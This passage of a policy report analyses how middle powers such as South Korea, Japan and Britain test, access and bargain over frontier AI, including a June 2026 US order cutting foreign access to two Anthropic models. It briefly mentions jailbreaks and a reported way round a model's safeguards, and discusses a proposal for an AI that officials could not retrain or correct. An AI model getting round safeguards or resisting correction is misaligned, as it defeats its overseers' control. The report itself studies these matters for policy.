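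A developer that refuses to let an institute test a model before release loses little beyond some free expertise and perhaps some goodwill, though journalists may notice. The institute can still test the public version, as South Korea's does. The American and British institutes have tested Chinese models as well as American ones. But testing after release is too late to stop a dangerous model whose weights are public, and it misses models that a company uses only internally.

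### Can shared methods reduce risk without power over developers?

Supporters of the network can reasonably argue that no government can write a sensible rule about dangerous abilities until its experts agree on how to measure them. Park Ji-hwan, who runs the Korean company ThinkforBL, told 김 that doctors needed long clinical experience to settle on the blood pressure at which to start treatment, and he expects AI standards to develop the same way. If South Korea's ministry ever names a required test in its notice on the largest models, the network's methods would help it write one that developers can't pass by choosing convenient settings.

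The smaller members can also find weaknesses that the US and UK institutes might miss. If a jailbreak works in Kiswahili, anyone with translation software can use it. Developers would normally apply a fix to the model or its filters everywhere, so Kenya's testers could in principle make a model safer for the whole world without any law. But the multilingual tests covered subjects such as fraud, piracy and privacy. To affect catastrophic risk in this way, the institutes would have to run similar tests using requests for help with weapons, under strict secrecy, and on models that developers could still fix.

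The objection is that institutes can observe but not act. France's institute touches on this in one of the short papers that accompanied the Seoul guide. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the French paper's advice that evaluators with limited resources should first ask which decision their work will inform and which results would change it. The Japanese and South Korean institutes often have no such decision to inform, because the model is already on sale and their governments have no power to withdraw it because of a bad result.

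The British case shows that an institute can get results without legal power, but the UK institute needed early access and a willing developer, which the joint tests didn't have. The case also doesn't show what would happen if the institute found a problem that was expensive to fix. The objection is therefore strongest when the stakes are highest. A developer will probably repair a faulty filter when a competent tester points it out, but if the tester advises holding back a model that cost billions of dollars, the developer can still release it.

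South Korea hopes for a larger role, similar to the one Tran imagines for "technological swing states". Kim told 김 that his institute would be willing to evaluate models if the United States and China ever needed a third country to do it, but he called this a hope and said South Korea would first need frontier technology and better testing skills. In August he told the British coordinators that his institute would gladly join any joint evaluation by the network's members.

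Developers may settle the methods before then. ZDNet Korea reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body for frontier AI. The body, provisionally called SAFA, would cover testing and accident response and could start work around the end of 2026. Jeon Jong-hong, the ETRI researcher who edits ISO's testing standards, objected that companies don't create a standard just by using the word, and that "making a document and making authority are different". OpenAI also proposed in September that governments use the network to share test results and agree on common criteria. That would give the smaller institutes more results to examine, but OpenAI would still choose which of its unreleased models anyone could test unless a law required wider access.

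## June 2026: the American order that cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models

For eighteen days in June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, with no exception for allies. Anthropic normally decides who may use its most restricted models. South Korea and Japan had only just secured places for some of their organisations in the programme for one of the two models, and they had to persuade Washington to restore access or wait.

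### Who had access before the order

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but kept it off general sale because the model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. Instead, the company gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their own software first. The 12 launch partners were all American technology or financial firms, and about 40 more American software companies followed, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On 2 June the company extended the programme to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people.

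Foreign banks and governments had spent the spring asking for access to Mythos, and some of them asked Washington. On 12 May, officials from Japan's three largest banks met the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was visiting Japan. The American side signalled that it would favour giving them access, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*. A day later, The Star's *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* (2026) cited a source who expected them to have it by the end of the month. Japan was included in the June expansion, but Anthropic did not name the new partners.

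In May, South Korea's science ministry was also seeking access and planning a memorandum with Anthropic, according to DigitalToday. On 3 June the ministry announced that the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), a government body, had joined Glasswing. Reuters reported that Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and SK Telecom were in the programme too.

Singapore had no such success that spring. MDDI (2026), the country's digital ministry, shows that a member of parliament tabled questions for 6 May about whether the government or local banks had the model. Tech Wire Asia reports that a minister, Tan Kiat How, said the government didn't have it and knew of no local bank that did. Officials were learning about Mythos from partners that had access. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a Financial Times list of fourteen countries in the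 June expansion, which includes neither Singapore nor any Gulf state. The list is at least two countries short of Anthropic's own count, so Singapore or a Gulf state could still have been included.

Seoul's and Tokyo's leverage probably mattered little here. Anthropic already wanted to make the model available in more countries, and it chose organisations whose software many other people rely on. A maker of memory chips used around the world would have been an obvious candidate even if its government had said nothing.

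The US government was meanwhile vetting the users. Anthropic gave officials a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them foreign, and the administration approved the list. The company then told officials that it had added about 50 more, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic removed it when the government asked.

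Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* cites WIRED's reporting to identify the company as SK Telecom. SK Telecom denies having ties to China, where it had seven employees and earned about $1.9 million in 2024. But its parent, SK Group, has extensive interests in Chinese semiconductors and energy. South Korea could thus ask for a place in Glasswing, but Washington could take that place away even before any export control applied.

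### The order and its reversal

On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners and Fable 5 to the public. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Three days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, access to either one. Officials feared that people could get round Fable 5's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks.

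Anthropic received the letter at 5.21 pm Washington time and had switched off both models by 10 pm. It switched them off for Americans as well, because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check nationality. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It added that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a transparent process set out in law.

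The order was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for companies by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The letter relied on powers that were not designed for models people use over the internet. No court ruled on the order's legality before the government withdrew it.

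The weakness in Fable 5 may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite reports that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, and that the SK Telecom affair had damaged officials' trust in Anthropic. If so, a company from a middle power inadvertently contributed to the order.

Anthropic had sent technical staff to Washington by 14 June, but the talks had stalled by 16 June. On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other American and foreign partners, but gives no date for KISA or anyone else abroad.

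### What other governments did in the meantime

Nam (2026) reports in *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* that KISA, Samsung and the other Korean organisations lost their access to Mythos. It is a little unclear how much they lost, since the order named only Mythos 5 and Anthropic said its other models, which ought to include the older Mythos Preview, were unaffected. The science ministry said it was checking the facts and discussing responses under the Office of National Security. Some Korean experts wanted the government to use the country's chip supply to bargain for access, but there is no public sign that it tried.

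President Lee Jae Myung had an unusually good opportunity to complain about the order when he sat beside Trump for about two hours at a dinner during the G7 summit in Évian, France. The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Asks Trump to Play a Role in Korean Peninsula Peace* lists Korea, the Middle East and shipbuilding among the subjects discussed, but not AI models. Lee may have judged that losing access to Mythos mattered less than any of these, although nobody knew then that the loss would last eighteen days.

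Anthropic opened its Seoul office on 17 June, during the ban, and signed its memorandum with the science ministry. The ministry could have refused to sign until Korean users had the models back. That would have embarrassed Anthropic, but the company was already trying to end the ban and could not do so itself. Nam (2026), in *Anthropic opens Seoul office to expand ties with Korean AI ecosystem*, reports that Naver had just given Anthropic's coding tool to all its engineers, the largest such deployment in Asia. Samsung and SK Hynix had invested in Anthropic. Korean customers and shareholders therefore had some influence over the company, but the US government decided whether to lift the ban.

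European governments were more open about what they wanted. British officials were already lobbying for an exemption, according to press reports cited by The National (2026). At the summit, delegates discussed a scheme that would let users in "trusted partner" countries or companies use the restricted models. They raised it mainly with US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen argued that shared access was in both sides' interest because their financial systems are connected. The National (2026) also quotes German chancellor Friedrich Merz as hoping for close coordination with Washington.

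Arab News' *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI* quotes one critic who called the American reaction "in some regards strictly nationalist". But no government is known to have threatened to withhold anything from the United States.

The order covered every British user, even though no middle power had a closer working relationship with Anthropic. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, alongside the US government and private testers. Anthropic says that together they spent thousands of hours on this work. As worded, the order also covered the institute's own British staff.

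### Whether any of them influenced the reversal

The timing is consistent with some foreign influence. Talks between Anthropic and the government had stalled by Tuesday 16 June, while G7 delegates were raising the subject with Lutnick. On Thursday, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had sat at the same table as Trump in Évian on Wednesday, and the company's own negotiators had strong reasons to keep negotiating.

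The rest of the evidence points to a settlement between Anthropic and Washington. An American official told Axios on the first day that work to harden the government's national security systems could be finished within weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026), which suggests that officials never meant the order to last long. Anthropic attributes the outcome to its work with the government and with partners such as Amazon, whose researchers had reported the weakness. Lutnick gave a similar explanation, saying that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to align Fable with American interests (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Both had reasons not to mention foreign governments, so the omission is only weak evidence that those governments played no part.

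The sequence in which users regained access is better evidence of whether foreign pressure worked. American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, and foreign ones were still waiting when the government lifted the order. If foreign pressure had worked, some allied organisations should have regained access early as trusted partners.

Pressure within the United States is also a simpler explanation. Anthropic had withdrawn a product it described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, many of them American, and about 100 cybersecurity professionals signed a letter asking the government to reverse course. This pressure arose because Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans. Greenberg Traurig now advises companies to work out which of their users are foreign nationals, in case there is another such order. If developers build reliable nationality checks, Washington could cut off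 South Korea or Japan while Americans went on using the same model. The affected governments would then have to get the order reversed without pressure from millions of American users.

### What Washington got

Before releasing Fable 5 again, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says it stops the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding work more often. Users everywhere got this version, so the US government changed the safeguards on a frontier model worldwide in less than three weeks. None of the Asian or Gulf governments has done anything comparable.

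The change probably did little to reduce catastrophic risk by itself. Anthropic's tests found that several weaker models, including one from China, could find the same flaws. It also says that American government researchers judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The company's other promises could matter more:

- to give American officials earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release
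- to tell the government quickly about serious ways round its safeguards and patterns of misuse
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research on AI security
- to work with other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation

Anthropic had let the US government test its models for nearly two years, so the first promise extends an existing arrangement. The company is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for how serious a weakness is. The scale would measure how much a weakness adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. By Anthropic's account, the weakness behind the June order would have scored low on the first two. An agreed scale might therefore have prevented the order, and might also help governments act faster on a more serious weakness.

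Every agency Anthropic names in these promises is American. Foreign users may still benefit, because a fault that American testers find before release is fixed for everyone. But a Korean or Japanese institute gets no right to test the model or see the results. Anthropic says only that it hopes the arrangement will become a template for global coordination.

In September 2026 developers also signed voluntary commitments with the White House. Companies can usually drop such commitments without breaking any law, but the June order had shown American developers that their government could take a leading model off the market in an evening, even on doubtful legal grounds. They therefore have a strong reason to keep promises to the US government, and much less to fear from breaking promises to Japan or South Korea.

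### Attempts to depend less on American models

South Korea was already funding a national foundation model project, which supports Korean companies trying to build near-frontier models with domestic technology. On 31 August Ha Jung-woo, the new vice-chairman of the presidential AI council, said that controls like those of June could return at any time and that South Korea needed to be able to make its own frontier models. But *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) also reports growing doubts about how the project evaluates its models, who will use them and whether they can compete. Ha wanted to review whether the project was still viable. Lim Jong-in, a security professor at Korea University, had said in June that replacing the leading models this way would be extremely difficult, and that the project made more sense as a way to build up Korean industry.

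Training compute gives a rough idea of how far South Korean and Japanese developers are behind the leaders. Schwab and colleagues found none that had used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model by 30 July 2026. Judging by Grok 4 and the usual growth in training runs, the leaders probably passed that figure around the middle of 2024. That would put the Korean and Japanese developers at least two years behind in training compute, though the gap in capabilities may be smaller, as DeepSeek's R1 suggests.

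The Tokyo start-up Sakana AI took a cheaper approach. In late June, while the ban was still in force, it launched Fugu, which coordinates several existing models. Constantin (2026), in *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*, reports that Fugu was designed to match Fable 5's benchmark scores without Sakana having to train a frontier model. Fugu is a private product rather than a national project, and good scores on some benchmarks don't make it equal to Fable 5 at everything. Its independence depends on which models it coordinates. Sakana can keep using open weights it has already downloaded, but an American company could switch off a model that Sakana reaches over the internet, as Anthropic did in June.

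Both governments also have agreements with more than one American developer. In May, OpenAI named South Korea and Japan as the first Asian members of its programme giving governments access to cybersecurity models. An OpenAI executive told DigitalToday that the company had enough computing capacity to offer broader access than Glasswing. A second American supplier helps if the first has a technical fault or raises its prices, but it helps much less if the US government restricts access. DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

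Lee responded to the ban partly by seeking closer ties with the companies it had affected. In July he hosted an AI summit in San Francisco and separately met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Broadcom, according to The Jakarta Post (2026). Financial News (2026) reports that Lee called South Korea the ideal place for Anthropic's main AI hub in Asia. A hub might make Anthropic more reluctant to lose Korean users, but it was already reluctant in June, when the order cut off their access.

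France tried to get something more durable. At the end of the summit, Emmanuel Macron said that several democracies would build a platform to set common standards for frontier models and share information about security, and that ministers would finish the work in September (Macron, 2026, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*). France had also brought the heads of non-American AI companies to the summit, which the G7 Research Group reads as a sign that other members want technological sovereignty. Macron did not mention any promise of notice before a future cut-off, or of continued access for bodies such as KISA, either of which would have given the platform some immediate value.

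### Would more national developers make the world safer?

The June order strengthened the case for national models in one respect. KISA and the other Glasswing partners were using Mythos to find software flaws before attackers did, and fixing a flaw in widely used software protects people in every country. Anthropic predicted in June that within six to twelve months many other companies would have models of similar ability and might release them without good safeguards. If that happened while the US government was withholding the best American models, a country with its own model could at least keep fixing flaws in the software that runs its power grid and banks.

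A government also has more power over developers at home. South Korea could pass a law requiring developers to submit models for testing before release, and enforcing it against Naver or Kakao would be much easier than enforcing it against OpenAI. Its safety institute would gain experience, which might make foreign developers take the institute more seriously. But a government that has paid for a national model wants it to succeed and may not want its own testers to delay it. Ha's stated priorities were faster decisions and fewer obstacles for industry.

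The main danger is that any one careless developer can cause a disaster that affects everyone. Suppose that each company able to build a very dangerous model has a 5 percent chance of releasing it without adequate safeguards. With five such companies, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. With eight, it is about 34 percent. The 5 percent is invented, and the increase would be smaller if companies copied one another's precautions, because they would tend to fail together. But newcomers may also be less careful than the leaders, since they have less experience and are trying to catch up. Each newcomer would also hold another set of weights that could be stolen, and would have to be included in any agreement to slow down.

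This applies only weakly to a model two years behind the frontier. Someone planning an attack could use a better model whose weights are already public, so the Korean project adds little risk unless it succeeds. If it succeeds, it will probably raise catastrophic risk unless South Korea also builds a much stronger testing system than six evaluators can provide. South Korea would also still depend on Washington, because the project would need American chips.

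Korean defenders may not need a frontier model of their own. In May the science ministry was preparing to share vulnerabilities it had found in simulated attacks using Claude Opus 4.7, an ordinary commercial model that the June order didn't cover. A somewhat weaker Korean model, or an open-weight model stored in Korea, could do much of the same work during a short cut-off.

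## Proposals for middle powers to bargain together

When South Korean organisations lost access to Mythos in June 2026, some Korean experts wanted the government to use the country's chip supply as leverage. South Korean companies make most of the memory that American AI chips need, and companies in Japan and the Netherlands control other steps in chipmaking. Several researchers want such countries to combine these strengths, but they disagree about what to ask for in return. Some want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Others want secure access to American models, or a frontier model that the middle powers own.

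### What chipmakers buy from middle powers

Leading AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chipmakers also need photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid for printing circuits on silicon, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Chatham House notes that the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines.

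| Product | Main suppliers among middle powers | Approximate share of world supply | Rough time to replace them |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | 80 percent in 2025 | Three to five years |
| Photoresist | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and others (Japan) | 90 percent | Two to three years |
| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100 percent | Ten years or more |

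The replacement times are guesses based on past projects. Micron, the American company that makes most of the remaining HBM, broke ground on a memory factory in Idaho in 2022 and expected its first output in 2027. After Japan restricted sales of photoresist in 2019, a Korean supplier needed about two and a half years to get its own EUV photoresist through Samsung's tests. ASML took about two decades to turn EUV from a research project into a machine for mass production. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, and that people close to the project expected it to make working chips around 2030. An American effort might go faster, because ASML makes the machines' light source in San Diego. That factory also gives the US government some control over ASML's exports.

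Cutting off memory supplies would hurt soonest, since Nvidia can't finish its leading chips without high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Photoresist spoils, so chipmakers can't store several years' supply. But TSMC already owns many EUV machines and could keep using them as long as it had spare parts and engineers to service them.

Existing chips would keep running even if supply stopped completely. Frontier developers use only part of the world's compute, so they could keep growing for a while by renting or buying more of it. Withholding supplies couldn't stop a training run already under way, but it could slow frontier AI over several years.

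### How governments have used these positions

In July 2019, Japan used its position as a supplier for its own purposes when it began requiring a separate licence for each shipment of photoresist and two other chip materials to South Korea. South Korea's Supreme Court had earlier ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans whom they had forced to work during the Second World War. Japan said it was worried about weak South Korean export controls, but most observers saw the licences as retaliation for the ruling.

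South Korea had been buying more than 90 percent of its photoresist from Japan, yet its chip factories kept running. Japan approved some shipments, Samsung found another source in Belgium, and the Korean government paid for local alternatives. Japan lifted the restrictions in March 2023, after a new South Korean president proposed that a Korean fund pay the victims instead. The restrictions may have contributed to this concession, but it took almost four years and a change of government.

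The United States set the aim when the Netherlands and Japan restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China. In 2019, after American lobbying, the Dutch government let the export licence lapse for an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine bound for China. The United States restricted exports of its own chipmaking tools in October 2022 and pressed both allies to follow, and they agreed in January 2023. Japan's controls on 23 kinds of equipment took effect that July, and Dutch controls on some less advanced lithography machines followed in September.

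The pseudonymous analyst guywj, writing in *The Future's Not Set*, concludes that ASML has given Europe "almost no real-world leverage" and has attracted more American pressure. guywj argues that the United States can always retaliate elsewhere, such as in defence, finance or trade. South Korea did somewhat better when it won waivers for its own factories in China, but these were exemptions from an American policy. No government is known to have used its place in the chip supply chain to demand a safety test or slower AI development.

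### Pax Silica, Washington's own coalition

The United States has organised many of these suppliers itself. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a group that aims to make supply chains for minerals, chips, energy and AI infrastructure more secure. The other founding members were Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, and ITIF (2026) counts 25 signatories by August. According to Brookings, the EU joined in late June after initial opposition from France.

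In June the United States also published a declaration on AI policy that commits signatories to favouring growth over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). By August, 35 countries had signed it. A signatory that later wanted to require developers to test models before release would have to explain how the requirement fitted that commitment.

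Brookings also discusses a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, which said that members of Pax Silica couldn't belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The immediate target was a rival AI organisation that China had launched in July with 29 founding members. But the draft didn't name China, and its wording could also cover a group set up by Japan, South Korea and Europe. Reuters couldn't establish whether Washington would send the letter.

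Membership hasn't given allies much protection. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) reports that ten countries, including Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UAE and Qatar, signed the declaration in November. Within days, the new American rule on remote access required licences for advanced chips going to Singapore.

### A coalition to stop superintelligence

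Conjecture, a London AI company, and ControlAI, a campaign group, proposed the most drastic plan in 2025. Middle powers would sign a treaty to prevent superintelligence without waiting for American or Chinese consent. The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of both the world's economic output and its population.

The population requirement is harder to meet. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia produce more than a quarter of the world's output but have about 9 percent of its population, so they would need India or several other populous countries to join them.

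The members would then put growing pressure on any country doing dangerous AI research outside an agreed system of inspection:

1. They would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them.
2. If a country's research crossed an agreed line, they would tighten the export controls and impose targeted sanctions.
3. If it went further, they would impose broad embargoes and finally cut it off from their economies altogether.
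4. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence, on the grounds that the research was as threatening as an imminent armed attack.

All members would escalate together, so that no single country faced all the retaliation. Conjecture and ControlAI hope that trade restrictions would make membership more attractive as the coalition grew. Eventually one superpower might join to pressure the other, and the last holdout would be isolated.

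The plan depends on the belief that automated AI research will produce a single winner, whose lead will grow until it can dominate everyone else. Members would have to believe this, or fear extinction, strongly enough to accept a severe trade war with their largest customers. They would also have to act early. A government that thought it was close to superintelligence might put up with a few years of isolation, which is partly why the plan includes more extreme measures.

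If superintelligence is as dangerous as Conjecture and ControlAI think, success would reduce catastrophic risk more than anything else middle powers have tried. But the final stage could start a nuclear war if it involved attacking an American or Chinese data centre.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by the American research institute MIRI, proposes a similar coalition led by the United States and China. MIRI also argues that an agreement could work without every country joining if its members controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access. Middle powers have a strong position in chip manufacturing, but American companies own most of the cloud.

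### Helping the United States in return for access

Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, thinks American companies will probably build superintelligence, and has proposed a plan to keep the middle powers independent afterwards. The plan is based on the view that the United States needs its allies' chips, diplomacy and armed forces to beat China. Under the plan, allies would ask in return for access to frontier models on the same commercial terms as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces.

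Allies could strengthen their position by hosting data centres, investing in developers and using so much AI that losing them as customers would be expensive. If the United States still refused them access, they would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Later they might demand "kill switches" to destroy American data centres if the United States broke the agreement.

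The June order suggests that hosting alone would not secure access. It covered foreign nationals wherever they were, so a data centre in Tokyo would not have kept Japanese users connected to Fable 5. The threat to supply China might be more effective, but carrying it out would help Chinese developers catch up and could intensify the race.

As a back-up, Forethought proposes that allies insist on a superintelligence that refuses to help the United States or China crush other countries. Forethought acknowledges that this protection would be worthless if American officials could retrain or replace the system, so the United States would have to give AI permanent military and political power. Inspectors would have to judge whether any group of people and other AIs could still overpower it, which Forethought compares to predicting the winner of a civil war. Nobody could correct the AI if it turned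 out to have the wrong aims.

The author also doubts that stronger middle powers would necessarily make the world safer. They could press the United States and China to slow down, but a world with more powerful states might have more wars and more racing. Alerting governments to superintelligence could also make it arrive sooner.

### Buying together

Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea use government purchasing instead of threats. Participating governments would commit a fixed share of their purchases in fields such as telecommunications, defence and robotics, and open their tenders to one another's companies. Public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works, so 1 percent of that total would be €20 billion a year, twice the public money in the EU's current tender for large AI data centres.

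The proposed model for cooperation is Airbus, which had a company responsible for delivery and binding orders from its first customers. Brookings contrasts it with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on standards and never produced a serious competitor to the American providers.

Brookings expects Washington to object even to this. The US might attach conditions to chip licences, impose tariffs on semiconductors or use security ties to discourage countries from joining. Noetra, the Japanese project that Brookings would build on, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it would be exposed to American export controls. Brookings advises against using access to lithography machines or memory to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation it wants to avoid.

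Joint purchasing would make a cut-off less harmful, but its effect on catastrophic risk would probably be small. The buyers could change that by purchasing only from developers whose frontier models had passed an independent test of whether they help users make biological weapons. A developer might accept this condition to win several governments' business. Brookings doesn't propose this, and the buyers in its proposal would mostly want reliable industrial systems.

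### A shared frontier model

Leicht (2026) estimates in *The Moonshot* that a more ambitious project, a frontier model built by a group of democracies, would cost about $500 billion over four years. Chips and data centres would account for $275 billion to $300 billion, and staff for about $65 billion. Another $80 billion would fund measures to maintain support among voters and in host regions, such as subsidised electricity. The rest would cover purchases of existing AI companies, rented computing, energy and access to foreign coding agents.

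The project would need about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, or roughly 7.5 million H100-equivalents. That is more than four times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Leicht warns that the figures could be far off. In an interview with Reed (2026), he estimated that every six months of delay would add $100 billion.

The likely first members are the EU, Canada and Australia. Leicht would also invite Britain, Japan and South Korea, but doubts they would reliably join, because they depend on American security guarantees. Without Japan and South Korea, the coalition would lose much of its leverage over the chip supply chain.

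The project would need that leverage because the United States could refuse to sell it chips. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which members would restrict supplies of EUV machines, raw materials and perhaps memory if Washington blocked the sales. This would also threaten Nvidia's business, giving the company a reason to lobby for the project. Washington would only have to let Nvidia sell to a willing customer, which is a smaller demand than asking OpenAI to delay a model. But Leicht admits that the shield is highly risky and would use up bargaining power that members might need elsewhere.

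*The Moonshot* ends by predicting that none of this will happen, because no treasury would spend so much on such a speculative project. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, published by the Oxford Martin School, is more hopeful. It argues that if countries pooled their existing and planned computing, they would probably have enough to produce frontier models within a few years, though keeping up would take much more investment. It also points out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

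guywj suggests trying something cheaper first. The same countries could pool their supply-chain positions and negotiate for access to American models. If the coalition held, they would save $500 billion, and if it broke up, they would have learned this before paying for a model.

A shared model might be safer than several national ones. Its owners could test it slowly and thoroughly because they wouldn't have to compete for consumers straight away. But governments that had spent $500 billion to catch up would be in a hurry. The project would also add the same risks as any other new frontier developer.

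### Should middle powers try to influence foreign developers?

*How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (Leicht, January 2026) argues that safety advocates should stop using middle powers to influence AI development in the United States and China. Leicht thinks an American developer that finds the EU's safety rules too burdensome can get the US government to intervene. He also doubts that the European rules add enough to California's law to justify the effort. He thinks most people who make important decisions about AI haven't heard of the campaign at the United Nations for "red lines" on AI.

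Leicht expects such attempts to become less effective. Foreign rules work best when officials can settle them quietly and companies adapt before politicians notice. This helped Europe's data-protection law, but AI is now too prominent for it to happen again. The American government also watches closely for foreign rules that affect its companies.

Leicht also thinks the attempts do harm. American opponents of safety measures can dismiss them as European imports, and a public campaign to constrain the United States makes treaties harder to negotiate. Governments in Europe or Asia may stop listening to advisers who want them to use their limited bargaining power to secure a benefit for the whole world. Leicht calls the Conjecture and ControlAI plan "admirably honest" about what influencing development would require, but thinks it would be almost impossible to win support for it.

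He would have safety advocates work on the following instead:

- defences against criminals and terrorists who use AI, including faster development of protective technology
- the economic position of countries whose workers could lose their income to American AI companies
- national AI strategies that make conflict less likely, since a country that fears falling behind might start a war or try to halt AI development

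*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) similarly argues that middle powers can compete in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. On access, Leicht's *Import Imperatives* recommends long-term government agreements with developers, secure data centres for sensitive work, and a weaker model from a trusted ally as a reserve. With these, a country could keep some services running through another cut-off.

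Oladimeji, replying from Nigeria, argues that governments need not choose between national interest and global safety, because a Nigerian official who understands how people can misuse AI can better protect Nigerians and contribute more to international negotiations. Leicht could accept much of this, since he too wants governments to have more expertise. They differ more over whether that expertise will influence events in the United States and China.

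The British experience is a stronger reply. The UK's AI Security Institute helped OpenAI fix weak safeguards for users everywhere, and there is no sign that this damaged the institute's reputation in Washington. Leicht's argument is more convincing as an objection to threats and burdensome laws than to this sort of cooperation.

Another difficulty is that defences at home work better against some catastrophes than others. Vaccines and repaired software would protect South Koreans from many attacks, whatever model the attackers used. They would do much less if an American developer lost control of a system able to outwit the people defending against it. Someone who worries mainly about loss of control may therefore prefer a small chance of influencing developers to a good chance of improving defences at home. Leicht would presumably answer that the chance is too small to justify the effort.

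### Why a member might take a separate deal

Any coalition that puts pressure on the United States has to stay together when the United States tries to split it. Suppose South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands threaten to withhold supplies unless the United States requires independent tests of new frontier models. The threat works only if all three keep to it.

The numbers here are invented. Success is worth 10 points to each country, but American retaliation costs each of them 4, leaving a gain of 6. Washington offers tariff relief and guaranteed chips, worth 8, to a country that leaves while the others are still united. Once the coalition is breaking up anyway, Washington has less reason to be generous, and leaving is worth only 1. South Korea's choice then looks like this:

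| | Japan and the Netherlands stay | Japan or the Netherlands leaves |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea stays | 6 | −4 |
| South Korea leaves | 8 | 1 |

South Korea does better by leaving, whatever the others do. Japan and the Netherlands face the same choice, so all three leave and get 1 point each, although they could have had 6.

A deposit that members lose when they leave could help hold the coalition together. With a deposit worth 3, South Korea would get only 5 by leaving a united coalition, so it would stay. But if it expected Japan to leave, it would leave too, because it would lose 2 by leaving and 4 by staying. Only a deposit worth more than 5 would make staying the better choice whether Japan stayed or left. Washington could respond by raising its offer from 8 to 12, and the deposit would then have to be worth more than 6.

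The proposals contain similar safeguards against defection. Leicht would have members irrevocably commit most of their money, talent and infrastructure. Brookings would give access to shared computing only to countries that kept contributing. The penalties for leaving have to be large, because Washington needs to win over only one important member to break the coalition.

Bargaining for safety can make a country more tempted to leave the group in exchange for American money, because it may benefit from safer models anyway. If Japan and the Netherlands could secure safety tests of AI models without South Korea, South Koreans would still benefit from them after their government took the money.

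A separate deal may also be worth less than it looks. G42's exemption from chip licensing expires in April 2027, and South Korea's trusted status under the AI diffusion rule ended with the rule. If South Korea valued the American offer at 5 instead of 8 because it doubted that Washington would keep the deal, it would stay in the group as long as it trusted the others to stay too. That trust may be hard to establish between Japan and South Korea after their 2019 trade dispute.

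### What the US–China talks mean for these plans

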